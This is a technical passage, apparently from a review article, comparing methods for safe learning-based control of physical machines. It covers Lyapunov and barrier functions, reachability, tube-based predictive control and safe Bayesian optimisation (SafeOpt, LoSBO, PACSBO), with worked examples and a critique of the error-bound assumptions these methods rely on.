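Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version eventually explores as much as a baseline algorithm that is given the effect of every safe action to within a chosen accuracy. The practical version lacks this second guarantee because finding the best policy exactly is intractable.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on the simulated pendulum whose known model has too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than at the start and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell. But they fixed β at 2 because the proven value was too cautious, and they acknowledge that the condition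 then holds with high probability only for each state separately. The theorem requires it to hold at all states simultaneously, so the theorem's guarantee with probability 1 − δ does not cover the experiment.

### Control barrier functions

A Lyapunov function requires steady progress towards one target, which is more than safety needs. A drone delivering a parcel should be free to fly anywhere that is safe. A control barrier function b is positive inside the set to be protected, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller may move towards the edge, but only gradually:

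b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) b(x)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that one step may use. If b starts at 1 and α is 0.5, b is at least 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two, so it never becomes negative. The 2019 overview *Control Barrier Functions* gives the continuous-time version of this condition, which limits how fast b may fall.

To allow for model error, the engineer tightens the condition by the most that the error can change b:

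b(predicted next state) − L_b β σ(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) b(x)

L_b is the Lipschitz constant of b. A safety filter replaces the learner's proposed input with the closest one that meets the condition. If the dynamics are linear in the input and the error bound does not depend on the input, the continuous-time version is a small quadratic programme, which a computer can usually solve within milliseconds.

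With b = 1 − x for the right-hand end of the rail and α = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − 0.1. At x = 0.5, the filter allows at most 0.15 metres to the right, so it would shorten the learner's move of 0.2 metres, even though that move was safe. At x = 0.8, it allows no movement to the right. Setting α to 1 removes this extra restriction, but the carriage can then approach the limit at full speed and brake at the last moment.

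If the uncertainty is large, there may be no input that meets the condition. With an error bound of 0.45 metres, a carriage at x = 0.8 has to move at least 0.35 metres inwards, which the motor can't do. The left-hand end of the rail adds a second condition, which for the same error bound is u ≥ 0.45 − 0.5(1 + x). Above an error bound of 0.5 metres, the two conditions contradict each other, so even a stronger motor couldn't meet both. At the centre with an error bound of 0.6 metres, for instance, the carriage would have to move at least 0.1 metres to the left and at least 0.1 metres to the right.

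This problem is worse if the uncertainty depends on the input. A machine usually collects most of its data during gentle manoeuvres, so the model is least certain about full braking, which is the input the filter needs in an emergency. Some controllers then relax the condition and penalize violations, but this gives up the guarantee. The alternative is to switch to a backup controller before the problem becomes unsolvable, which requires knowing in advance where that will happen.

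The engineer also has to find b. For the pendulum, b has to take into account the angular velocity and the strength of the motor as well as the angle. Using 1.5 minus the angle fails because a rod at 1.4 radians that is swinging outwards fast will break the limit whatever the motor does. A valid b describes the set of recoverable states, which the next method computes.

### Reachability

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and the residual, which it calls the disturbance. The controller tries to keep the machine within its limits, while an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance that the error bound allows at each state. For each starting state x, the value V(x) is the smallest distance to the limits that would occur if both sides played perfectly,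 with distances outside the limits counted as negative. The states where V(x) is at least zero form the largest set in which the controller can keep the machine under every disturbance the bound allows.

Suppose a drone is falling at 2 metres per second and can accelerate upwards at 5 metres per second squared at full thrust. Without any disturbance, it needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.40 metres to stop. If a disturbance can pull it down with up to 1.5 metres per second squared, only 3.5 remain for braking, and it needs 0.57 metres. If the bound is 3, it needs 1 metre. At a height of 0.8 metres, V is 0.23 with the bound of 1.5 and −0.20 with the bound of 3, so the state is safe only under the smaller bound.

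For more complicated machines, a computer finds V by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, on a grid of states. The solution also gives the best defensive action at each state. The learner can take any action while V is above zero, and the defensive action replaces its choice when V reaches zero. The method works with any learning algorithm because it requires no assumptions about the learner.

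Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process's 95 per cent interval at each state as the disturbance bound, so the 95 per cent applies to each state separately. But they prove that the bound does not have to hold everywhere. A drone at V = 0.23 has to cross every contour of V between 0.23 and 0 before it hits the ground. If the bound holds at every state on just one of these contours, the defensive policy can stop the drone there, even if the bound is wrong everywhere else.

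This requirement is much weaker than a uniform bound, but it is hard to check. The controller would have to compute the probability that the bound holds along a whole contour, and available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points. Fisac and colleagues therefore tested only the current state in flight. After each measurement, the controller calculates the probability that the disturbance is still inside the interval used for the safety analysis. If that probability falls below a threshold, the controller switches to the defensive policy, even far from the boundary.

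For example, the original interval might be 0 ± 1.96, which contains 95 per cent of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If new measurements shift the mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, the interval contains only 68 per cent of the new distribution. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the controller would stop relying on the analysis and retreat.

Three experiments tested the framework on real quadrotors, which had to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or a ceiling at 2.8 metres. An existing controller kept the quadrotors level, so the safety analysis had only two state variables, height and vertical speed.

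The drone started in mid-air with all the learner's parameters at zero, so it went into free fall. The safety policy applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. This happened repeatedly before the learner managed, after about 40 seconds, to make the drone climb towards its target. After 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target. The frequent interruptions slowed learning, because the learner gained little information about its own policy while the safety policy was flying the drone.

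**Updating the safe set.** The drone began with a cautious disturbance bound of 1.5 metres per second squared in both directions. After 10 seconds of flight, it fitted a Gaussian process and computed a new safe set, which took about two seconds. The new set was too large because 10 seconds of data had produced too narrow a disturbance interval. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of this interval, and the safety policy repeatedly intervened to keep the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a third set, between the first two in size, and the interventions stopped.

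After 45 seconds of flight, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The drone's analysis allowed for disturbances of up to 2 metres per second squared but did not include this wind. The drone hit the ground several times when it flew without the online test. When the test was running, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

The second and third experiments are more informative than a run in which everything goes to plan, because in both the drone relied on a faulty safety analysis and, with the online test, still did not crash. However, the test depends on some warning of the danger. The fan's effect grew as the drone descended, so the drone could measure a small mismatch before it met a large one. A sudden downdraught just above the floor might have given it no time to react.

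Like the Lyapunov test, the method needs a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid over two variables has 10,000 points and a grid over six has 10¹², which would need 8 terabytes of storage at 8 bytes per point. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a machine into loosely connected parts and analyse each part separately, but not every machine can be split this way.

### Tubes and a way back

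Model predictive control avoids the grid by considering only the states that the machine might reach soon. At every step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon and applies only the first. The robust version surrounds the planned path with a tube, a series of regions that contain every trajectory the error bound allows.

Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids as the regions. The first is the current state. To get from one region to the next, they replace the known model h by a straight-line approximation around the centre, and add an allowance for everything this leaves out:

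β σ(centre) + L_g r + ½ L′ r²

Here r is the largest distance from the centre to any state-input pair in the region. The first term is the model error at the centre. The second allows for changes in the residual across the region, where L_g is the residual's Lipschitz constant. The third allows for the curvature of h, where L′ is the Lipschitz constant of h's derivative. The algorithm then encloses the result in a new ellipsoid and repeats the calculation.

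Prediction errors add up from step to step. For the carriage, the tube extends 0.1 metres to either side after one step and 0.4 metres after four. Including feedback in the plan slows this growth. If the controller corrects half of any deviation at each step, the tube extends only 0.19 metres after four steps and never more than 0.2. Koller and colleagues include such corrections but fix their strength in advance, because optimising it as well proved difficult.

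The plan must keep every region of the tube within the limits, and the last region must also lie inside the backup region, where the backup controller can keep the machine safe. The controller may find such a plan at one step but fail to find another at the next. If that happens, it carries out the rest of the old plan and then hands over to the backup controller.

The proof is by induction. The machine starts in the backup region, where it is safe. Each new plan the controller finds leads back to that region within a tube that stays inside the limits. If the controller finds no new plan, the previous one still leads back there within such a tube. So there is always a safe way to continue, and if the error bound holds, the machine never breaks its limits. This guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

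The length of the horizon matters. Suppose the carriage's backup region extends 0.5 metres to either side of the centre, and the carriage is at x = 0.5. The learner wants to make a full move of 0.3 metres to the right. The plan is then to make two full moves back, without feedback because the motor has no power to spare:

| Step | Planned position | Range allowed by the error bound |
|---|---|---|
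| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

The whole range first lies inside the backup region after the third step, so the controller needs a horizon of at least three steps to allow this move. But each extra step also widens the tube, until it no longer fits.

Koller and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation where the controller had to explore a pendulum's dynamics. With a horizon of one step, the pendulum could move only slightly outside the backup region, and the controller soon stopped learning anything new. Four steps gave the best results. With five, predictions for the end of the plan were too uncertain early on, when the model had little data. Simultaneously planning two trajectories with the same first action also helped. One was a cautious path back to the backup region, and the other was longer and aimed at the task.

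This joint planning avoids a weakness of safety filters that replace the learner's proposed input with the closest safe one. Koller and colleagues describe a machine that can step left, step right or stay still. The largest reward is on the left, where the machine is forbidden to go, and a smaller reward is on the right. The learner always proposes a step to the left, and the closest safe action is to stay still, so the machine never moves. A planner that accounts for both the limits and the rewards would go right.

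In their experiment, Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller from the simulated pendulum's true dynamics and chose the backup region from its true region of attraction, neither of which an engineer would usually know. They also fixed β at 2, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did.

### Tubes that stay narrow

The ellipsoids can grow very quickly, because each approximation adds to the error of the one before. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, keep the tube narrow with a contraction metric. This is a way of measuring distance under which a feedback controller pulls any two trajectories together at a rate of at least ρ. They compute it before the machine starts. The controller then has to predict only one extra number, the size s of the tube. In the simplest case, with a constant error bound e measured in the same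 distance, this size follows the equation

ds/dt = −ρ s + e

so a tube that starts with zero size never grows beyond e/ρ, however long the horizon.

They compared the two methods on a simulated drone with six state variables, which had to fly over a hill with an unknown air cushion near the ground. The ellipsoids of an earlier version of Koller and colleagues' method grew exponentially, and the calculation failed after about one second of predicted flight, while the new tube stayed bounded. The new method works only if a suitable metric exists and the engineer can find it, which is not the case for every machine.

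Learning during the flight can also stop the controller from finding a plan, because new data can shift the prediction so that the new error band extends beyond the old one. Suppose the old model predicts a wind between −0.10 and 0.10, and the new one predicts a wind between 0.03 and 0.13. A plan that was safe for winds of up to 0.10 is no longer safe under the new band alone, and the controller may fail to find another. But if both bands are valid, the wind must lie in their overlap, between 0.03 and 0.10, so the old plan still works. Dubied and colleagues use this overlap and let the planner mix the predictions of its old and new models. They prove that the controller will then always find a plan if it found one at the start.

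In the simulation, the drone that learned in flight reached the region around its destination 6 per cent sooner than one that used only its initial data, and its tracking cost was 9 per cent lower. Each iteration of the optimiser took 89 milliseconds on average and the controller replanned every 150 milliseconds, so even two iterations would take too long on the laptop used. β was set to 3 without a derivation, and the limits on the slope of the air cushion's force came from the true function.

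*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee on what the machine learns. Many methods for safe exploration assume that someone can return the machine to its starting point after each attempt, but this algorithm runs continuously, without these resets. Like the method of Koller and colleagues, it always keeps a way back to a safe region, but the machine does not have to take it until learning is finished.

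The algorithm considers all the dynamics consistent with the error bound. A plan must be safe under all of them and, under at least one, must lead to a state where the model is uncertain. The machine may not reach that state, because the true dynamics may be different. It learns something either way, because it either collects a useful measurement there or ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model was wrong. Prajapat and colleagues use this to prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the machine can perform its task almost as well as if it had known the dynamics from the start.

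The finite number can be very large. For a squared-exponential kernel, n state variables and a tolerance of ε, it grows like (1/ε²)(ln 1/ε)²ⁿ, ignoring constants and smaller factors. At ε = 0.1, the factor (ln 1/ε)²ⁿ is about 28 for two state variables and about 22,000 for six. Prajapat and colleagues also show a worst-case lower bound for any algorithm, with a similar formula but an exponent of n/2 instead of 2n.

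In simulations of a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six, the algorithm's cumulative deviation from ideal performance was about a tenth of that of two simpler strategies, one that never learned and one that explored before turning to the task. Computing a plan for the car took 32 milliseconds on average. To save time, the implementation samples a limited number of possible dynamics instead of checking all of them.

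The error bound is interchangeable in all these controllers. Jagdt and colleagues used their fast approximation of a Gaussian process in a predictive controller, and the safety argument stayed the same because the approximation has its own uniform error bound. Dubied and colleagues note that their proofs work with any bound that holds at all states and times.

### How the methods compare

The last column of the table gives the largest move to the right that each method allows the carriage at x = 0.5, where the motor's limit is 0.3 metres.

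| Method | What the engineer must supply besides the error bound | State variables in the tests above | Largest move allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | A function v, a first safe policy, Lipschitz constants | 2 | 0.3 while exploring |
| Barrier function | A function b that some input can always satisfy | No test described | 0.15 with α = 0.5 |
| Reachability | Only the limits on states and inputs | 2 | 0.3 |
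| Tubes | A backup controller and its region; Lipschitz constants or a contraction metric | 2 to 6 | −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3 for horizons of one, two or three steps |

A negative number means that the carriage has to move to the left.

Reachability needs the least prior knowledge and finds the largest safe set, but its grid limits it to a few state variables. It is still cautious, because it assumes that the residual is as harmful as possible at every moment, and real wind usually isn't. Barrier functions and tubes can handle machines with more state variables because an engineer has already done part of the work by finding b or a backup controller. A Lyapunov function suits a machine with one target state, such as a pendulum held upright. For a machine that has to move around, a tube is usually better.

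Engineers can also combine the methods. For example, the value V from a reachability analysis can serve as a barrier function, and a Lyapunov function can define the backup region for a tube.

None of these choices makes up for a wrong error bound, and the experiments did not use proven bounds, because these can be too large to be useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues set β to 2, Dubied and colleagues set it to 3, and Fisac and colleagues used 95 per cent intervals, which correspond to a β of 1.96. The worked example for the proven formula gave a β of 16.3, which would raise the carriage's error bound from 0.1 to 0.81 metres. That is far more than the motor can correct, so none of the four methods could certify any action anywhere on the rail.

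The posterior standard deviation would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.018 to bring the bound back down to 0.3 metres, the most the motor can resist. This standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby measurements, so the reduction would take about seven times as much data around every state, and slightly more because β grows as data come in.

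## Safe exploration and the failures found in its implementations

Safe exploration means trying new controller settings on a real machine without ever trying an unsafe one. Suppose a drone flies acceptably, but an engineer wants it to follow its path more closely. One controller setting, the gain, determines how hard the drone corrects a deviation. A higher gain may improve tracking, but too high a gain makes the drone overcorrect, swing back and forth and crash. The engineer does not know at what gain this happens, and has to fly the drone to find out how well a gain works.

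The methods in the previous section learn the machine's dynamics. Most methods in this section learn a performance score for each controller setting, which is simpler. They need no model of the machine, because every test flight gives a noisy measurement of the score. A setting counts as safe if its true score is at least a threshold h, so the safe set here contains settings rather than states.

Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the scores measured so far and uses it to choose the next test. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that tuned controllers this way on real hardware. The method is attractive mainly because it needs few tests, but in its ordinary form it can pick a dangerous setting that looks promising.

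### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced the algorithm SafeOpt in 2015 to prevent this. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from, the threshold h, a scaling factor β and a Lipschitz constant L for the score. As Fiedler and colleagues describe it, the algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. For every setting, compute an interval that extends β posterior standard deviations to either side of the posterior mean. If there is an earlier interval for the same setting, keep only the overlap.
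2. Extend the safe set. If a safe setting has a lower bound of b, every setting within a distance of (b − h)/L is also safe, because the score can't fall below h over that distance.
3. Find the candidate maximisers. These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, so that they might still be the best.
4. Find the candidate expanders. These are the safe settings that would enlarge the safe set if their score turned out to be as high as their upper bound.
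5. Among all these candidates, test the one with the widest interval.

Suppose the engineer knows that a gain of 1.0 is safe. The threshold is 0, L is 2 per unit of gain, and β is 2. The Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05. The first flight, at a gain of 1.0, scores 0.6. The posterior mean at that gain is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the lower bound is 0.50. Dividing by L gives 0.25, so all gains from 0.75 to 1.25 are safe.

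The model is least certain at the two ends of this range, 0.75 and 1.25, where the intervals are equally wide. At a gain of 1.25, the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.08. That gain could be the best one, and a high score there would enlarge the safe set, so SafeOpt can test it next. If the flight scores 0.9, the lower bound at 1.25 rises to 0.79, and the safe set reaches up to a gain of 1.64.

If β and L are right, SafeOpt avoids every unsafe setting with probability at least 1 − δ, and it eventually finds the best setting it can reach through safe ones. It will miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap.

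The choice of β makes a large difference. With β = 16.3, the value from the earlier worked example, the lower bound after the first flight would be −0.22, which is below the threshold even though the drone scored 0.6 on that flight. The engineer would need about 66 flights at a gain of 1.0 to certify the range that β = 2 certifies after one flight.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller. According to Stenger and colleagues, this work introduced safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics. The algorithm started from one safe controller and accepted a new one only if the model predicted that its performance would meet a minimum level.

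Their version drops the Lipschitz constant and counts a setting as safe if its own lower bound is above the threshold. In the example above, this rule would certify gains from 0.71 to 1.29 after the first flight. But the range now depends entirely on β and the kernel. If the engineer doubled the length scale, the same flight would certify gains from 0.42 to 1.58.

The quadrotor experiments used β = 2. Fiedler and colleagues count them among several reported successes, which show that a guessed β can be useful in practice. Other researchers have applied SafeOpt or its variants to robot learning, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe test harms a patient.

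### What happens with a guessed β

The known implementations of SafeOpt use a guessed β, typically 2, 3 or 4, instead of the proven one. To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. They checked whether the function stayed within two posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean everywhere.

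On average, the bound failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets for each function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, so the bound must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

The proof of the bound helps explain this pattern. Part of the prediction error would remain even without noise, and this part depends on the function, so redrawing the noise does not remove it. As printed, the experiment also took measurements from only a quarter of the range on which it checked the bound. Far from the data, the bound with β = 2 places the function between −2 and 2 (assuming a prior variance of 1), so a function that exceeds 2 there violates the bound in every data set.

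A failed bound does not always cause an accident. It is dangerous when the lower bound is too high, because an unsafe setting can then look safe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. In the table, "final performance" is how much of the distance from the threshold to the best possible score the algorithm covered. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative, which does not need the norm.

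| Method | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
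| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The main text of the paper reports only the worst function for β = 2, where 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. The average failure rate is much lower, but SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist, so it should hold for each function separately. With δ = 0.01 and a norm limit of 2.5, the average failure rate was 0.86 per cent, but the rate on one function was 13 times the permitted 1 per cent.

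The proven β with the correct norm limit prevented all unsafe tests, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling the limit as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

A wrong kernel can also invalidate the guarantee. When the length scale was four times too long, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings even with β set by the formula. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average, but both are far above 1 per cent.

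### Why trial and error cannot set β

Fiedler and colleagues point out that β cannot be tuned on the machine, because hard safety requirements apply from the first test. If an engineer started with β = 2 and raised it after the drone crashed, the crash that showed β was too low would be the event the method was supposed to prevent.

A short run of successes, such as the spacecraft robot's 20 runs without a collision, is also weak evidence. A β that worked on one machine may not work on the next, since the failure rate differed so much between functions.

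Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious but does not enforce hard safety limits. This caution may be enough for a small robot that survives a fall. But if a few crashes are acceptable, an algorithm designed to learn from them can explore less conservatively and may find a better controller.

### The norm that engineers cannot supply

Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the RKHS norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into the upper bound that the proven β requires.

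One of these formulas expresses the norm as a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies. With the squared-exponential kernel, the penalty grows extremely fast with frequency. For a prior variance of 1, a ripple only 0.001 high, with crests one length scale apart, that fades out over a few length scales has a norm of about 36. Adding it to a function with a norm of 10 could raise the norm to nearly 40. The ripple would make no practical difference to the drone, and the engineer could not detect it in scores with a noise of 0.05, so an engineer may know everything that matters about the drone and still not know the norm.

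Recent work often still makes the assumption. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows for many kinds of noise but assumes the norm is known.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) determines which settings are safe separately from choosing which to test. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L for the score and a bound E on the noise. After a test measures a score of y, LoSBO treats every setting within a distance of (y − E − h)/L from the tested one as safe, where h is the lowest safe score.

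The guarantee follows because the true score at the tested setting is at least y − E and falls by at most L per unit of distance. If the noise on the drone's score never exceeds 0.1, the first flight is enough to show that gains within (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.25 of 1.0 are safe, the same range as SafeOpt with β = 2. The guarantee has no failure probability and does not depend on the kernel or the norm. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, but a poor β only wastes tests, so the engineer can tune it freely.

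LoSBO had the best final performance in the table, although SafeOpt also received the correct Lipschitz constant and, in one row, the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's result to setting β = 2, which is too optimistic as an error bound but makes LoSBO explore faster. The experiment favoured LoSBO in one respect, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do for a real machine.

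A large noise limit E makes LoSBO very cautious because it does not average repeated measurements. With E = 0.6, LoSBO could not certify any new gain from a score of 0.6. Fiedler and colleagues nevertheless set E to twice the true limit in their tests. Otherwise, noise could push the measured score of a safe setting below the threshold, and an operator might stop the machine unnecessarily. They have not proved that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it can get stuck in unusual cases.

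Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of parameter settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant avoids the grid by searching separately within the safe ball around each tested setting, and Fiedler and colleagues ran it on functions of up to ten parameters.

Researchers have since applied the approach to cars. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, mention ongoing work on an automotive tracking controller, and Stenger and colleagues describe using the Lipschitz method to tune a car's lateral controller, which handles its sideways motion.

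### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know?

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) objects that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown as well. As with the norm, measurements aren't enough to determine the Lipschitz constant. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that measurements can't give an upper bound on it unless they cover every input. Measuring the slope would also require tests, which would have to be safe before the constant was known.

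An error in L is as dangerous as an error in β. If the drone's score falls by 4 per unit of gain instead of the assumed 2, a true score of 0.6 at a gain of 1.0 drops to −0.4 at 1.25. Both SafeOpt and LoSBO would have certified that gain as safe.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe reply that engineers can derive L, the limit on slope, from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Engineers can at least check what a limit on slope means against their experience, which they can't do with a limit on the RKHS norm. This is a good argument for quantities such as force or torque, but a performance score adds up a setting's effects over a whole test and can be much steeper.

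*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each step multiplies the distance from the target by a number a. With a = 0.9999 the machine slowly approaches the target, and with a = 1.0001 it slowly drifts away. Starting from a distance of 1, the two cases reach 0.99 and 1.01 after 100 steps, and 0.00005 and 22,000 after 100,000 steps. If the score is the final distance, the Lipschitz constant for the long test is at least 100 million. Short tests keep the constant manageable, but they can miss a slow instability.

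The score is therefore likely to be steepest at the edge of stability, where an error about the slope also does the most damage. On balance, LoSBO's assumption is easier to discuss and sometimes easier to justify, but the engineer still has to get it right before the first test.

### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO is designed to estimate the norm during exploration. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements up to noise and calculates the norm of each. Its upper limit on the norm is the average of these norms plus a margin to account for the finite number of functions. In an example where the true norm was 1, the limit fell from 5.71 with 5 measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

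The guarantee assumes that the average norm of all such random functions is at least the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this assumption is false, especially if the true norm is large and there are few measurements. They reduce the risk by generating functions with large norms, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a ranking. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as the limit. With the paper's settings, it can discard almost 80. If the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated norms, the limit has at least a 90 per cent probability of being high enough, with 99 per cent confidence in the sampling. Combined with δ = 0.01 for the noise, this guarantees only an 89.1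 per cent probability that a run contains no unsafe tests, even if every assumption holds.

The assumption about the distribution matters more. Each generated function is a sum of up to 500 copies of the kernel with random coefficients between −1 and 1. Before any measurements, the root mean square of their norms is about 13. A score that drops sharply at the edge of stability could have a far larger norm, and a few measurements taken where the score changes slowly would not reveal it. Tokmak and colleagues concede that their setting is essentially Bayesian, with a prior on the unknown function. They argue that a guessed norm limit also imposes prior knowledge, and that theirs at least adjusts to the data.

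In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice. But these functions were also random sums of kernel copies, so the test shows only that the method works when the assumption is roughly true. It did not check whether real machines satisfy that assumption.

The extension of the guarantee to a whole run also has a gap. In the proof, the algorithm keeps the lowest limit found so far, on the grounds that it was valid when computed. (The printed pseudocode keeps the highest instead, but it starts from infinity, so the limit would never fall.) Each limit has up to a 10 per cent chance of being too low, so the lower of two limits can have up to a 20 per cent chance, and more rounds add to the risk.

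Both methods also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. The score is often smooth there even if it is steep in unsafe regions, so the algorithm can explore faster. In simulations of six standard control tasks, including a lunar lander in wind, the 2025 method improved the score every time and never tested an unsafe setting. SafeOpt often failed when the guessed norm was small, and it usually explored little or stopped early when the guess was large.

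Both methods have also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum. PACSBO ran 15 tests and the 2025 method ran 30, all without a failure. These results show the methods can run on hardware, but two short trials on one kind of pendulum are little evidence of how often the norm estimate fails. The 2026 method by Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues avoids the norm but relies on a similar assumption.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) avoids a prior by measuring the function on finer and finer grids. For each grid, the method calculates the smallest norm of any function through the measured points. This number rises towards the true norm as the grid becomes finer, and for many kernels the theory predicts the form of the curve. Suppose the squared norm is 60 for a grid spacing of 0.4, 80 for 0.2 and 90 for 0.1. These values lie on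 the line 100 minus 100 times the spacing. Extending the line to a spacing of zero gives a squared norm of 100, so the estimated norm is 10.

The function has to be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the grid has to be fine enough for the predicted curve to apply. The method does not cover the squared-exponential kernel because the necessary theory does not exist yet. Most importantly, the method needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to try. An engineer has these when replacing a slow control algorithm with a fast approximation, because a computer can evaluate the slow algorithm anywhere. During safe exploration, the engineer does not know in advance which points are safe. Wenzel and colleagues write that their method removes a major obstacle to the practical use of learning-based control, but it does not remove that obstacle for tests on a real machine.

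### Exploring when no action is certifiably safe

The methods above assume there is always a safe setting to return to. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) considers a machine that is already moving and has no backup controller. It uses a control barrier function, which may leave the controller with no permitted input when the model is too uncertain.

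Their algorithm then switches from pessimism to optimism. It applies the input that would raise the barrier function fastest if the most favourable value within the error bound were true. If the input works, the machine moves away from danger. If it doesn't, the measurement corrects the model, and the algorithm tries again. Capone and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe with high probability if it can measure and update often enough to find a good input before it reaches the limit. (The theorem prints the condition on the time between measurements the wrong way round.)

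The algorithm was tested only in simulation. A car's cruise control started with no model of the car, and for about the first six seconds the filter often could not certify any input. For a drone near the ground, this period lasted about two seconds. Both systems stayed safe with a measurement every 10 microseconds. When measurements were less frequent, some runs failed, although fewer than with random inputs.

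Such a rate is unrealistic for a Gaussian process on ordinary hardware. Adding one measurement to a thousand others takes about a million operations, or 100 microseconds on a computer that performs ten billion a second. The simulated drone's thrust acceleration could also reach 15,000, about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is metres per second squared. The proof again requires a known bound on the RKHS norm, this time for every component of the dynamics.

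## Why data alone cannot certify safety

Each method so far has needed an assumption that measurements could not confirm, such as a prior, a limit on the RKHS norm or a Lipschitz constant. No better algorithm can remove this need, for the following reason:

1. A machine only ever has finitely many measurements.
2. For any state it has not visited, there are functions that agree with all the measurements and take any value one likes at that state.
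3. Some of these values would carry the machine out of the safe set.
4. The measurements are the same whether the true function is a dangerous one or a harmless one. A rule that uses only the measurements therefore gives the same answer in both cases, and if the answer is "safe", it is wrong in one of them.

A safety certificate for an unvisited state always depends on an assumption about how functions behave between measurements. Even a visited state is safe to revisit only if the dynamics have not changed since the last visit.

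### Two winds that fit the same data

The carriage must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its rail, and its motor can move it up to 0.3 metres per step. Suppose it has measured the wind every 10 centimetres along the rail, without noise, and found none. These data fit a wind that is zero everywhere, but they also fit one that is zero except within 1 centimetre of x = 0.75, where it peaks at 0.6 metres outwards. With the second wind, a carriage that stops at 0.75 and then makes a full move inwards ends up at 0.75 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.05, off the rail.

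A Lipschitz constant below 60 rules out the second wind, whose slope reaches 60. If the constant is 2, the wind midway between two zero readings is at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 metres, which the motor can resist. Measuring every centimetre would reveal the bump in the second wind, but not one narrow enough to fit between the new readings.

A prior also excludes the bump, but less explicitly. The readings are equally likely with the bump and in calm air, so Bayes' rule leaves the relative probability of the two winds unchanged. If the bump is a million times less likely than calm air after the measurements, that ratio came entirely from the prior.

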